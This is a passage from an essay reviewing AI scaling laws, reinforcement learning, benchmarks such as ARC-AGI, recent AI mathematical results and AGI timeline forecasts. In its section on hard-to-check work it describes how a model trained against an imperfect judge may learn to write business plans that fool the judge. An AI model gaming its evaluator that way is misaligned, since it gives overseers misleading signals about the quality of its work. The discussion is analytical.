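3. Lower error brings broader ability.
4. That ability keeps broadening until it amounts to general intelligence.

Premises 1 and 2 together form the *continuation premise*, that performance will keep improving. Premises 3 and 4 form the *sufficiency premise*, that these improvements would be enough to produce AGI. Someone could accept the continuation premise and still expect only better text prediction. And even if a big enough network would be an AGI, the world could run out of text, chips or electricity before anyone can train one.

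### The early scaling laws

At the Chinese company Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used about 50 years of GPU time to measure how error changes with data. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger samples of the same datasets, roughly doubling the sample each time. In all four fields the error followed a power law:

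error = *a* × (amount of data)^(−*b*)

Under a power law, each doubling of the data divides the error by the same factor, which depends on the exponent *b*. Theorists had mostly predicted that *b* would be 0.5 or 1, but the measured values were between 0.07 and 0.35. For translation it was about 0.128, so halving the error takes about 225 times as much data. If *b* had been 0.5, it would have taken four times as much. Better network designs lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper.

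OpenAI then found similar laws for language models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, varied the number of parameters (another name for weights), the amount of text and the compute, and each had its own power law. The one for compute was:

loss = (constant / compute)^0.050

Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. This trend held while compute grew by a factor of 100 million. The network's shape had little effect on the loss, even when researchers changed the ratio of its width to its depth 40-fold. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend ending, but noted that it would have to flatten out before the loss reached zero.

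GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. OpenAI reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) that the power law had continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations.

GPT-3 could also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In one test, LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage shows that the answer must end the sentence, so a language model also gives some probability to words that would continue it. When the researchers put some solved fill-in-the-blank examples before the question, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76 to 86 percent, compared with a previous record of 68 percent. The same examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 percent, so models gained the ability to use them as they grew.

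GPT-3 did less well on other tests. It did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and on one set of factual questions it scored 30 percent with examples in its prompt, while a much smaller model trained for the task scored 37 percent. A bug had also left some test questions in the training text, and OpenAI couldn't afford to train the model again. Brown and colleagues found that this had only a small effect on most test scores.

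### What ten times the compute buys

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute to train larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended making the model about 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd at first, because the exponents Kaplan's group reported show that adding data lowers the loss faster than adding parameters. The group favored larger models because they need fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

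Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They thought the earlier advice from Kaplan's team was wrong partly because the team had planned every run as if it would have the same length. The learning rate was therefore still too high when the shorter runs ended, which made training on less data look worse than it was. Most of the team's models were also very small.

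Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in one formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. The published constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

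DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models make a good comparison because they used about the same compute. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but trained on almost five times as much text. The last row of the table gives a model with ten times Chinchilla's compute and about 3.16 times as many parameters and tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
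|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |

Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, as the formula suggested. The further drop in loss from 1.94 to 1.86 is less than 4 percent, and it lowers the perplexity only from about 6.9 to 6.5. The drop looks bigger if we count only the loss above the 1.69 that nobody can remove, which falls from 0.25 to 0.17, or by 29 percent. Halving that part would take about 90 times the compute.

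These constants turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered much of the data from the position and colour of each dot in one of DeepMind's charts, and found that the published formula didn't fit it. DeepMind had rounded the exponents too much, and its fitting program had stopped before it found the best values. Margins of error as narrow as the published ones would have required over 600,000 experiments.

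The corrected constants give a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.92 with ten times the compute. These totals hardly change, but the floor rises from 1.69 to 1.82. This leaves Chinchilla only 0.16 above the floor, rather than 0.25, so scaling can remove about a third less loss. The new fit still supports training on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that this ratio holds even though DeepMind's parameter counts are ambiguous by up to 15 percent.

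A formula that fits past results well may still be bad at forecasting. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes a test in which researchers fitted the Chinchilla formula to DeepMind's smaller runs and used it to predict the larger ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the smaller and larger runs grew, up to a factor of 50. Companies may do better with their own data. OpenAI said it had predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute (quoted in Patel, *Will scaling work?*, 2023). There is strong evidence that loss falls smoothly with scale, but the exact loss of a model 1,000 times larger is much harder to predict.

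### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Companies usually plot the gains from RL and longer reasoning as test scores, which often rise *log-linearly* with compute:

score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute)

When a chart with a logarithmic compute axis shows a straight line, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model, shows accuracy on the AIME maths contest rising from about 33 to 66 percent as RL compute grew 100-fold, or about 16 points for each factor of ten. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before, though the straight line can make the increases in compute look equal.

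The line also has to bend eventually, because nobody can score more than 100 percent. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve:

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

*C* is the RL compute, *C*mid is the amount that gives half of the total gain, and *B* controls how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 21 percent, its ceiling is 61 percent and *B* is 1. It reaches 41 percent at *C*mid, 57 percent with ten times as much compute, and just under 61 percent with 100 times as much. The middle of the curve looks log-linear, so someone who saw only that part could easily expect too much from the next tenfold increase in compute.

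Khatri and colleagues tested the curve on a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. They also found that the ceiling depends on the method. In one comparison, they raised it from 52 to 61 percent just by doing the arithmetic in the network's last layer more precisely. Each ceiling applies to a fixed model and set of problems, and a larger model had a higher ceiling, so reaching one doesn't mean that RL has stopped working in general.

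*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 12 and 14 billion parameters and checked how well curves fitted early in training predicted later scores. The predictions were reliable in maths up to about twice the compute, but less reliable in coding and planning.

These models are tiny compared with those of leading companies, which publish very little about their own RL. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that RL now scales like pre-training on "a wide variety of RL tasks". He is in a good position to know, but his company depends on this being true, and he gave no scaling curves.

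The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord accepts that RL improves models but thinks it has become too expensive to scale much further. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he uses OpenAI's o1 chart to compare the effects of reasoning time and RL compute. Letting the model reason 100 times longer raised its AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent. Each tenfold increase in RL compute raised the score half as much as a tenfold increase in reasoning time, so the same gain would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 shows a similar trend, with the score rising from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

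According to Ord, companies could afford such increases only because they started from almost nothing. If RL makes up 1 percent of a model's training cost, using ten times as much RL raises the total cost by 9 percent. By July 2025, xAI was using about as much compute on RL as on pre-training for Grok 4, and at that level a tenfold increase in RL makes training 5.5 times as expensive. Ord estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more RL compute. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing each chip in the data centre with five entire data centres and using the world's entire electricity supply for five years.

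He concludes that most further gains will have to come from longer reasoning, which a company pays for every time somebody uses the model. Training costs the same however many people use the model.

Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Epoch AI agrees that longer reasoning is often the cheaper way to solve a hard problem, but says the 10,000-fold figure depends on a few points from a chart whose compute axis has no numbers. RL methods have probably also improved since o1. For example, the method Khatri and colleagues recommend has more than twice the slope of an older one, though at a much smaller scale.

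Reasoning is getting cheaper, too. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million to reach the same score. Its price per token was higher, but the total cost still fell by about two-thirds. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability falls five- to tenfold every year. If the fastest rate holds, a job that costs $50,000 today might cost $500 in two years.

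Ord gives strong reasons to doubt that companies can keep multiplying RL compute as they did between 2024 and 2025. His argument is weaker as a prediction that progress will slow, because it depends on RL not becoming much more efficient.

### Did pre-training stall?

In December 2024, Sutskever told a conference that pre-training as we know it would end, because there is only one internet. Ord later wrote in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the growth of pre-training compute had "stalled out" and that reinforcement learning had taken over.

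The scaling laws would have failed if larger pre-training runs had stopped lowering the loss, but they could still be correct if companies merely stopped making the runs larger. Ord's claim is about the size of the runs, and it fits OpenAI's decision to use less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

The pause didn't last. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's pre-training loss began to fall much faster in early 2026. Amodei said in February that pre-training was still producing gains at Anthropic.

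The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a broader view of the same period. Sarma and colleagues point out that leading benchmarks often stop being difficult within two years, which makes them bad at showing long trends. The index instead estimates the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of many models together, so it can compare models that never took the same test. Between o3 in April 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, scores rose from 149 to 174, or about 16 points a year. The size of a point is arbitrary, so the scores don't show how far away AGI is, but they make it hard to conclude that progress had stalled.

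It is less clear how much of this progress came from scale, since most of this year's Claude models used less than a fifth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. The 2026 results are therefore very good evidence that known methods can keep improving, but weaker evidence that the improvement comes from greater scale.

### Text, chips, electricity and money

The table shows roughly what larger training runs would need, starting from the size of Grok 4's. The estimates are based on four months of training with Nvidia H100 chips, each rented for $2 an hour and needing 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. The figures in the text column are based on the whole run being pre-training, with 20 tokens per parameter.

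| Size of run | FLOP | Text (tokens) | Chips | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion | 125,000 | 0.18 GW | $0.7 billion |
| 10 times larger | 5 × 10²⁷ | 130 trillion | 1.25 million | 1.8 GW | $7 billion |
| 100 times larger | 5 × 10²⁸ | 410 trillion | 12.5 million | 18 GW | $72 billion |
| 1,000 times larger | 5 × 10²⁹ | 1,300 trillion | 125 million | 180 GW | $720 billion |

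Text is probably the first of these to run out. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, though the true number could be three times higher or lower. They expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. By the 20-to-1 rule, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a training run about 50 times larger than Grok 4's.

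Developers can stretch the supply of text by reusing it. GPT-3's training already went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. They can also train on images, video, or synthetic data, which AI models produce.

In 2023 Patel presented the argument about synthetic data as a debate between a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic says that an AI able to write a good scientific paper would need 100,000 times more data than exists, and that a few efficiency improvements can't close that gap. The sceptic adds that nobody has shown that RL can increase a model's underlying abilities. The believer replies that RL can work even if a model succeeds only occasionally. If it solves one problem in 100, training can reinforce that solution, and soon it solves ten. The believer also argues that RL is helped by the fact that judging an answer is often easier than coming up with one.

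Companies have since trained reasoning models much as the believer described, which weakens the sceptic's case. The sceptic's case still has some force for work that is hard to check. A program can verify a million solutions to maths problems overnight but not a million business plans, and a model trained on its own bad judgements may repeat them.

A run ten times larger than Grok 4 would need 1.8 gigawatts, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. A run 1,000 times larger would need more than a third of the power the United States generates on average. Newer chips do more calculation with the same energy, so the real numbers should be lower, but power stations and transmission lines take years to build. The larger run would also need 125 million H100s, or fewer, better chips, and chip factories take years to build too.

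Money may limit growth less than electricity does. Even $720 billion is only about 0.6 percent of the world's annual output. Patel's believer calculates that a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would cost less than 1 percent of world output. That run would be about 400 times the size of Grok 4's. But investors would have to expect an enormous return, and a company also has to pay for failed experiments and for running the finished model.

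Training compute could plausibly grow another 10 to 100 times with technology close to today's. Growing it 1,000 times would take much more efficient chips or a huge construction programme. People disagree more about what this growth would achieve. Amodei expects it to be enough, or nearly enough, for general AI, but Sutskever doubts it, and Ord thinks RL has already made the gains that took little compute.

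Efficiency can keep growing after spending stops growing. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, considers a developer who uses the same amount of energy every year and calculates how much of the removable loss would disappear in ten years. With no gains in efficiency, the loss falls by only 14 percent. If efficiency doubles every two years, much as it did under Moore's law for computer chips, the loss falls by 25 percent. If efficiency triples every year, which is Genewein and colleagues' estimate for algorithms alone, the loss falls by about half.

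## Does scaling produce general intelligence?

Larger training runs keep lowering a model's loss, but AGI would also have to reason, learn and invent. The sufficiency premise is that these abilities improve as the loss falls, until the model can do most cognitive work.

### Why better prediction might not bring better reasoning

In 2021 the machine-learning blogger nostalgebraist, who signs as "nost", tried to pin down why some people expected language models to become AGI. Nost's *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021) sets out the enthusiasts' argument in four steps:

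1. More compute and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. The loss could fall all the way to its floor, where only the true randomness of text is left.
3. A model at that floor would have a large share of all human abilities, because people use those abilities when they write.
4. The loss falls fast enough to make models noticeably smarter at a scale people can reach.

Nost accepts the first three steps. A model that could perfectly predict a debate between the world's leading economists would have to understand economics. But we can't infer from this how much compute such a model would need, and the abilities that matter most for AGI might hardly affect the loss.

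Suppose one token in a million depends on a difficult piece of reasoning. If a model learns to do that reasoning and its loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 1, its average loss drops by only 0.000004. The training signal for the skill is therefore very weak, and a researcher watching the average loss would not notice that the model had learned it.

The enthusiasts' main evidence for the last step was that GPT-3 seemed much smarter than GPT-2, but nost doubted that the tests showed this. OpenAI mostly tested GPT-3 by putting 10 to 100 solved examples in its prompt. On most tasks it did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned on each task. Either GPT-3 could do far more than the tests showed, or its extra size had added very little.

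It is also unclear how the solved examples help. Nobody can learn French from 100 translated sentences, so GPT-3 must have already learned French. Experiments by another blogger, janus, suggested that the examples mostly indicated that the user wanted a translation. Without the examples, the model often didn't attempt to translate. A larger model may therefore score higher because it is better at the task or at identifying what the task is.

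Some of nost's predictions held up well. Larger models automated a lot of routine language work. Nost also expected them to fail less often but just as strangely. In one GPT-3 sample, the wizard Dumbledore dies, then turns up alive in hospital, and then the story becomes a cheerful film review. People still commonly complained about baffling mistakes in 2025.

Another prediction was that abilities would almost always improve smoothly. Nost added a correction a few months later, in November 2021, after early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, showed some abilities appearing suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

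Nost's central prediction was wrong. Nost thought larger models wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't, and that their abstract reasoning would achieve little. This year, language models have helped to prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for over a century. However, developers had also trained these models with RL to reason at length, whereas nost was writing about the effects of size. The results show that language models can reason, but not that they learned to through scale alone.

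### Problems unlike the training data

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, thinks skill is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer with enough training data can make a system skilled at almost any task. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets.

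His test, ARC-AGI, uses puzzles that should be new to whoever takes it. Each puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill in every closed shape", and then apply it to a new grid.

| Version | Design | People | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles, many with a single rule | About 64% on average on the public evaluation puzzles | GPT-3: 0%. GPT-4o: 5%. Preview of o3 (December 2024): 76%. Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026): 96% |
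| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Grid puzzles that combine rules or make them depend on context | About 60% on average; at least two people solved each puzzle | Under 5% at launch. Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026): 85% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the goal | People can finish all the games | Leading models at launch: under 1% |

Results on the first two versions of ARC-AGI were good evidence for Chollet's view until reasoning models arrived. Four years of larger language models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, raised the score on the first version by only five points. Then o3 scored higher than the average person on it, and Gemini 3 Deep Think did the same on the second version within a year of that version's release.

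A sceptic can reply that developers train their models for the test. OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the public practice puzzles, though not on the hidden ones used to score it. Companies can also generate thousands of similar puzzles for training. Sarma and colleagues report that test questions from widely used benchmarks have leaked into training data.

The third version makes practice harder, but its scores are easy to misread because they depend on the square of a model's efficiency compared with a person's. If a person finishes a level in 10 moves and a model takes 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1 percent. A model can therefore finish levels and still score near zero if it takes many more moves than a person. The launch scores also predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, so they don't show how today's best models would do.

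In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) makes a harsher version of the same objection, arguing that language models are good only at individual tasks whose solutions are in their training data, and at close variations of those tasks. They can do one task and fail at another so similar that any person who could do the first could also do the second. Ruthenis argues that the models seem to generalise well because people don't know what was in the training data.

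This is hard to reconcile with the scores on ARC-AGI-2's hidden puzzles, and even harder to reconcile with proofs of previously unproved theorems. But the launch scores on the games suggest that leading models were still much worse than people at working out an unfamiliar situation for themselves, at least in March 2026.

Chollet argues against deep learning in general, as well as language models. He favours using a neural network to guide a search for short programs that explain the examples. He proposes that AI will count as AGI when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC-AGI-3 was such a task when it came out.

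### A thousand lifetimes of reading

Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words by age 20. GPT-3 trained on roughly 225 billion words, about 1,000 times as many. Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 50,000 times as many words as the person takes in.

Amodei replies that childhood is the wrong comparison, because pre-training also has to provide some of what evolution gave humans. He told Patel that human learning ranges from evolution, through long-term and short-term learning, to immediate reactions. He places pre-training between evolution and long-term learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term learning.

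The size of the genome is a problem for this reply. GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, nearly 500 times the 750 megabytes that could store a human genome. Evolution can't have given people anything like that much detailed knowledge. It could have given them something more compact, such as an excellent learning rule, but then today's networks may lack it. Sutskever's point that people also quickly learn recent inventions like programming makes this explanation more plausible.

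Still, AGI doesn't have to learn efficiently if developers have enough data. A company can train a model once, at enormous expense, and then run as many copies as it has chips for. Inefficient learning matters where data is scarce, as with a rare disease or the unusual accounts of a family firm.

The need for so much training data also counts more clearly against language models than against deep learning as a whole. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in three days of training, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime. But EfficientZero, a 2021 descendant of MuZero, learned a set of Atari games from two hours of play each and did slightly better than human testers on the median game. This shows that a deep network trained by gradient descent doesn't always need many lifetimes of experience, although Atari games are very simple and nobody has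 shown the same efficiency in ordinary work.

### Learning on the job

Patel employs video editors who spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. He says a language model does perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking good clips from a transcript, but he can't help it improve as he could a new employee. For that reason, he thinks he wouldn't hand over the whole job even if the model could use a computer perfectly.

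Amodei replied that few people complain about this with coding agents. An engineer might take six months to learn a large program, but a model can read the program into its context and start work. Patel pointed out that programming is unusual because the code records in writing much of what a newcomer needs to know. In many jobs, most of that knowledge is in people's heads.

Amodei's simplest solution is a longer context. Someone who reads and hears 30,000 words a day would fill a million tokens in about 25 days, and six months would take about 7 million.

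Long contexts require a lot of memory because a transformer stores numbers for every earlier token to avoid calculating them again. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 would need about 0.33 megabytes per token. A million tokens would fill 330 gigabytes, slightly more than four H100 chips can hold, and six months of context for one worker would need about 30 chips. Newer designs can use less memory, and Amodei considers this an engineering problem.

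A long context also has to work well. Patel said people notice models getting worse as the context fills up. Amodei said this may happen when developers train a model on short contexts and then sell it with longer ones.

In February 2026 Amodei thought that broad training and learning from context might be enough for his "country of geniuses". He also thought companies had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. That period isn't over, and developers still generally freeze a model's weights before release. Agents can keep notes, but reading notes about a job isn't the same as getting better at it through practice.

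This remains a serious objection to language-model continuity, unless longer contexts turn out to be enough. It also affects deep learning more broadly, because new training tends to overwrite old skills in any network that learns by gradient descent. Sutton thinks solving the problem requires new learning algorithms, but those might still train deep networks.

### Work that is hard to check

RL works best when a program can test the answer. Without such a test, even a fairly good judge can teach the wrong lesson.

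Suppose a model writes 1,000 business plans and ten are good. The judge approves nine of the good ones, but also 5 percent of the 990 bad ones, or about 50. Training then reinforces 59 plans, about 85 percent of them bad. The model may well learn to write plans that fool the judge. Training with an exact test would have reinforced only the good plans.

Ruthenis predicted that gains from RL in subjects where answers are easy to check wouldn't usefully carry over to other subjects. AI judges and longer reasoning might help, but only by a fixed amount. Models would become reliable tools for particular tasks but fail when applied to different ones.

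A year later, Amodei told Patel the opposite, saying that Anthropic was already seeing "substantial generalization" from checkable tasks to others. He gave no figures. He said he could be wrong if models learn to do every checkable task and some of the others, but never all of them.

Some public evidence supports him. The models that solved five of the six Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025 wrote their proofs in prose, which is harder to mark than a numerical answer. But a proof is still either valid or invalid, which isn't true of advice to a grieving friend.

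Even in programming, AI-written code that passes its tests may not help much with the job. Patel raised a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but got about 20 percent less done. Amodei answered that the gains at Anthropic were unmistakable. He estimated that coding models were speeding up its work by 15 to 20 percent overall, up from perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. Anthropic sells coding models, so it has an interest in that estimate, but it also has little reason to keep using tools that slow it down.

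This objection has weakened the least. The great successes of 2026 are mostly in mathematics and code, where results are easiest to check, so they are weak evidence about management, politics or literature. Other deep learning systems face the same difficulty as language models. Any system that learns from reward needs a source of reward, and a system that uses a world model to plan towards a goal needs a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. People do learn to run companies without a reliable score, so it must be possible to learn such skills without one.

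### The physical world

LeCun and others argue that text teaches a model too little about how objects behave. A model that can explain how to carry a full cup of tea across a room may not be able to control a robot arm well enough to do it.

The best reply is that training on text and images already helps robots. In 2023 Google DeepMind took models trained on pictures and text from the web and trained them further on records of robot movements. The resulting system, RT-2, writes its movements as tokens, as a chatbot writes words. In situations that weren't in the robot data, it succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for the earlier RT-1, which lacked the web training. It could also pick up an object that would work as a hammer, without having been trained to.

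By 2025 Physical Intelligence had built a robot system, π0.5, that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. When trained on data from about 100 places, it did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained in that home. This is good evidence that varied training data helps robots to generalise, much as it helped GPT-2. However, tidying a room is much easier than rewiring an old house or looking after a toddler.

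Robotics is harder to scale than text because the web holds trillions of written words but few records of exactly how hands move. Companies have to collect much of this data by having people steer robots. Simulation can help, though simulated cloth and water don't behave quite like the real things.

It isn't clear how much AI's weakness at robotics matters for AGI. If AGI means AI that can do most cognitive work, it doesn't need to fold laundry, though an engineer or a surgeon does need to understand physical objects. The weakness is mainly evidence against the idea that a model trained almost entirely on text could be enough. It is hardly evidence against deep learning, since the most promising robot systems are deep networks, and several were built from models trained on text.

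### Original discovery

In March 2025 Ruthenis expected a stream of misleading or cherry-picked reports about AI models making discoveries. If a model suggests ten ideas and a scientist recognises the good one, the scientist has done the difficult part. In one case he criticised, the scientists had also chosen a problem where they already knew there was an easy discovery to make.

This year's mathematical results are much harder to explain away. A computer checks every step of a formal proof, so its acceptance doesn't depend on a reader interpreting it generously.

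In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. Most results took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all came from one agent working from one prompt. So people chose the problems but mostly didn't help solve them.

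That is roughly one group of results for every 11 problems, and some groups contain only partial progress. But a mathematician who made progress on hundreds of open problems would still be the most productive in history, even if they failed at nine out of ten they tried.

OpenAI also signed a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*. A standard formula estimates how many prime numbers there are up to a large number *x*. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis limits the formula's error to about *x*^θ, for some fixed θ below 1. The full Riemann hypothesis lowers θ to ½, so for *x* = 10²⁰ the error would be at most around 10¹⁰. Human experts have worked through the proof, and one called its implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

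As late as August, Claude had made progress only on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, according to Howlett, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with Claude for months and announced the proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he explains that he was trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and that he steered Claude to the right place to try them. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him. Among other things, it suggested repeating a key step more times as the size of the problem grows.

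The result is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean community confirmed it the next day. Two separate tools showed that the code proves the actual Riemann hypothesis, not an easier statement with the same name, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

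Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding Claude. It is therefore better evidence that Claude can contribute original mathematics than that Claude could have found the proof alone. OpenAI's single-prompt results are better evidence that AI can work independently, though the problems were less famous.

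In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Tim Gowers observed that the model had used some very advanced human mathematics, but he didn't think any human should get credit for the solution itself. Human mathematicians also build on other people's work, so the model's use of existing mathematics doesn't by itself support a sceptic's claim that models only recombine human ideas.

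The models have been much worse at explaining what they found. Alpöge said that written versions of his proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and experts who read his short outline couldn't make sense of it. Even when a model supplies both a written proof and a Lean one, the two may differ. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't match its written argument.

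Ruthenis said his other predictions might not hold if AI solved mathematics. AI hasn't done that, as most of OpenAI's 4,000 problems are still unsolved, but it has got much further than he expected. His prediction about discovery was wrong, at least in this subject. His prediction about work that is hard to check could still be right, because formal mathematics is among the easiest work to check. Choosing which questions are worth asking is harder to check, and people still do most of it.

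Claude is a language model with further training, so the claim that such models can't discover anything no longer counts against either version of continuity. They may still be unable to make discoveries in particular sciences. A biologist has to wait weeks for an experiment, which may give an ambiguous result.

### What came from scale and what came from other techniques

Pre-training on more text seems to have given models most of their fluency and general knowledge, and much of their ability to tell what a user wants. It improved their performance on unfamiliar puzzles much less. Scores on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of such puzzles, jumped with o3, and Lorica attributes much of that model's overall gain in capability over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Longer reasoning and practice on similar puzzles probably also contributed to the jump.

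The techniques also depend on scale. Suppose a model tries a problem 1,000 times. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, RL has about ten successes to reinforce. A weaker model that succeeds once in a million attempts has only a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding even once, so it will almost certainly learn nothing from RL. Better pre-training can turn the weaker model into the stronger one, so it is misleading to credit RL alone for the reasoning that follows.

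Ruthenis thinks the need for so much help is evidence against language models. He argues that if they had the beginnings of general intelligence, even the crude agents of early 2023, which ran GPT-4 in a loop, would have brought it out. This is a fair criticism of the strong scaling hypothesis, but a less convincing argument that language models can't become general. A talented child who never goes to school won't prove theorems either, even though schooling doesn't create the talent.

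The added techniques are weaker evidence against the prosaic AGI hypothesis, because Christiano allowed for familiar mechanisms of this kind. A proof checker like Lean is also a familiar tool. But a hypothesis that allows for so many additions is hard to refute. If a company fixes continual learning next year, supporters will be tempted to call the fix familiar, whatever it is. They could make the hypothesis easier to test by saying now which fixes they would count as new ideas.

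## What the hypothesis did to timeline forecasts

Whether AGI still needs a new idea also affects how forecasters can predict its date. If it needs one, the date depends on when somebody has the idea, and forecasters can do little more than guess from how often such ideas have come along before, as Alexander did with his waiting-time rule. If existing methods are enough, the date is roughly when a company can afford enough compute. Forecasters have records of chip prices, budgets and algorithmic efficiency, so they can extend those trends until they reach the amount of compute needed, though that amount is hard to estimate.

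### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast based on the hypothesis in her 2020 report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, which she shared in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*. She asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model using only the methods and knowledge of 2020. In line with the prosaic AGI hypothesis, she assumed that some amount would be enough, and she was mostly uncertain about how much.

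Nobody had trained such a model, so she looked for comparisons in biology and gave each one a weight:

| Anchor | What training might resemble | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The computation one brain does in about 30 years | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks that last seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with tasks that last hours or days | 30% |
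| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with tasks that last weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, on tasks that last years | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since neurons evolved | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent, as Epoch AI explains, covers the possibility that all the anchors are much too low.

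The lifetime anchor is the simplest. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it does about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years. Grok 4's training used about 500 times as much, so the unadjusted anchor was too low, as Cotra suspected. Her highest anchor, the computation done over the course of evolution, was an estimated 10⁴¹ FLOP or so.
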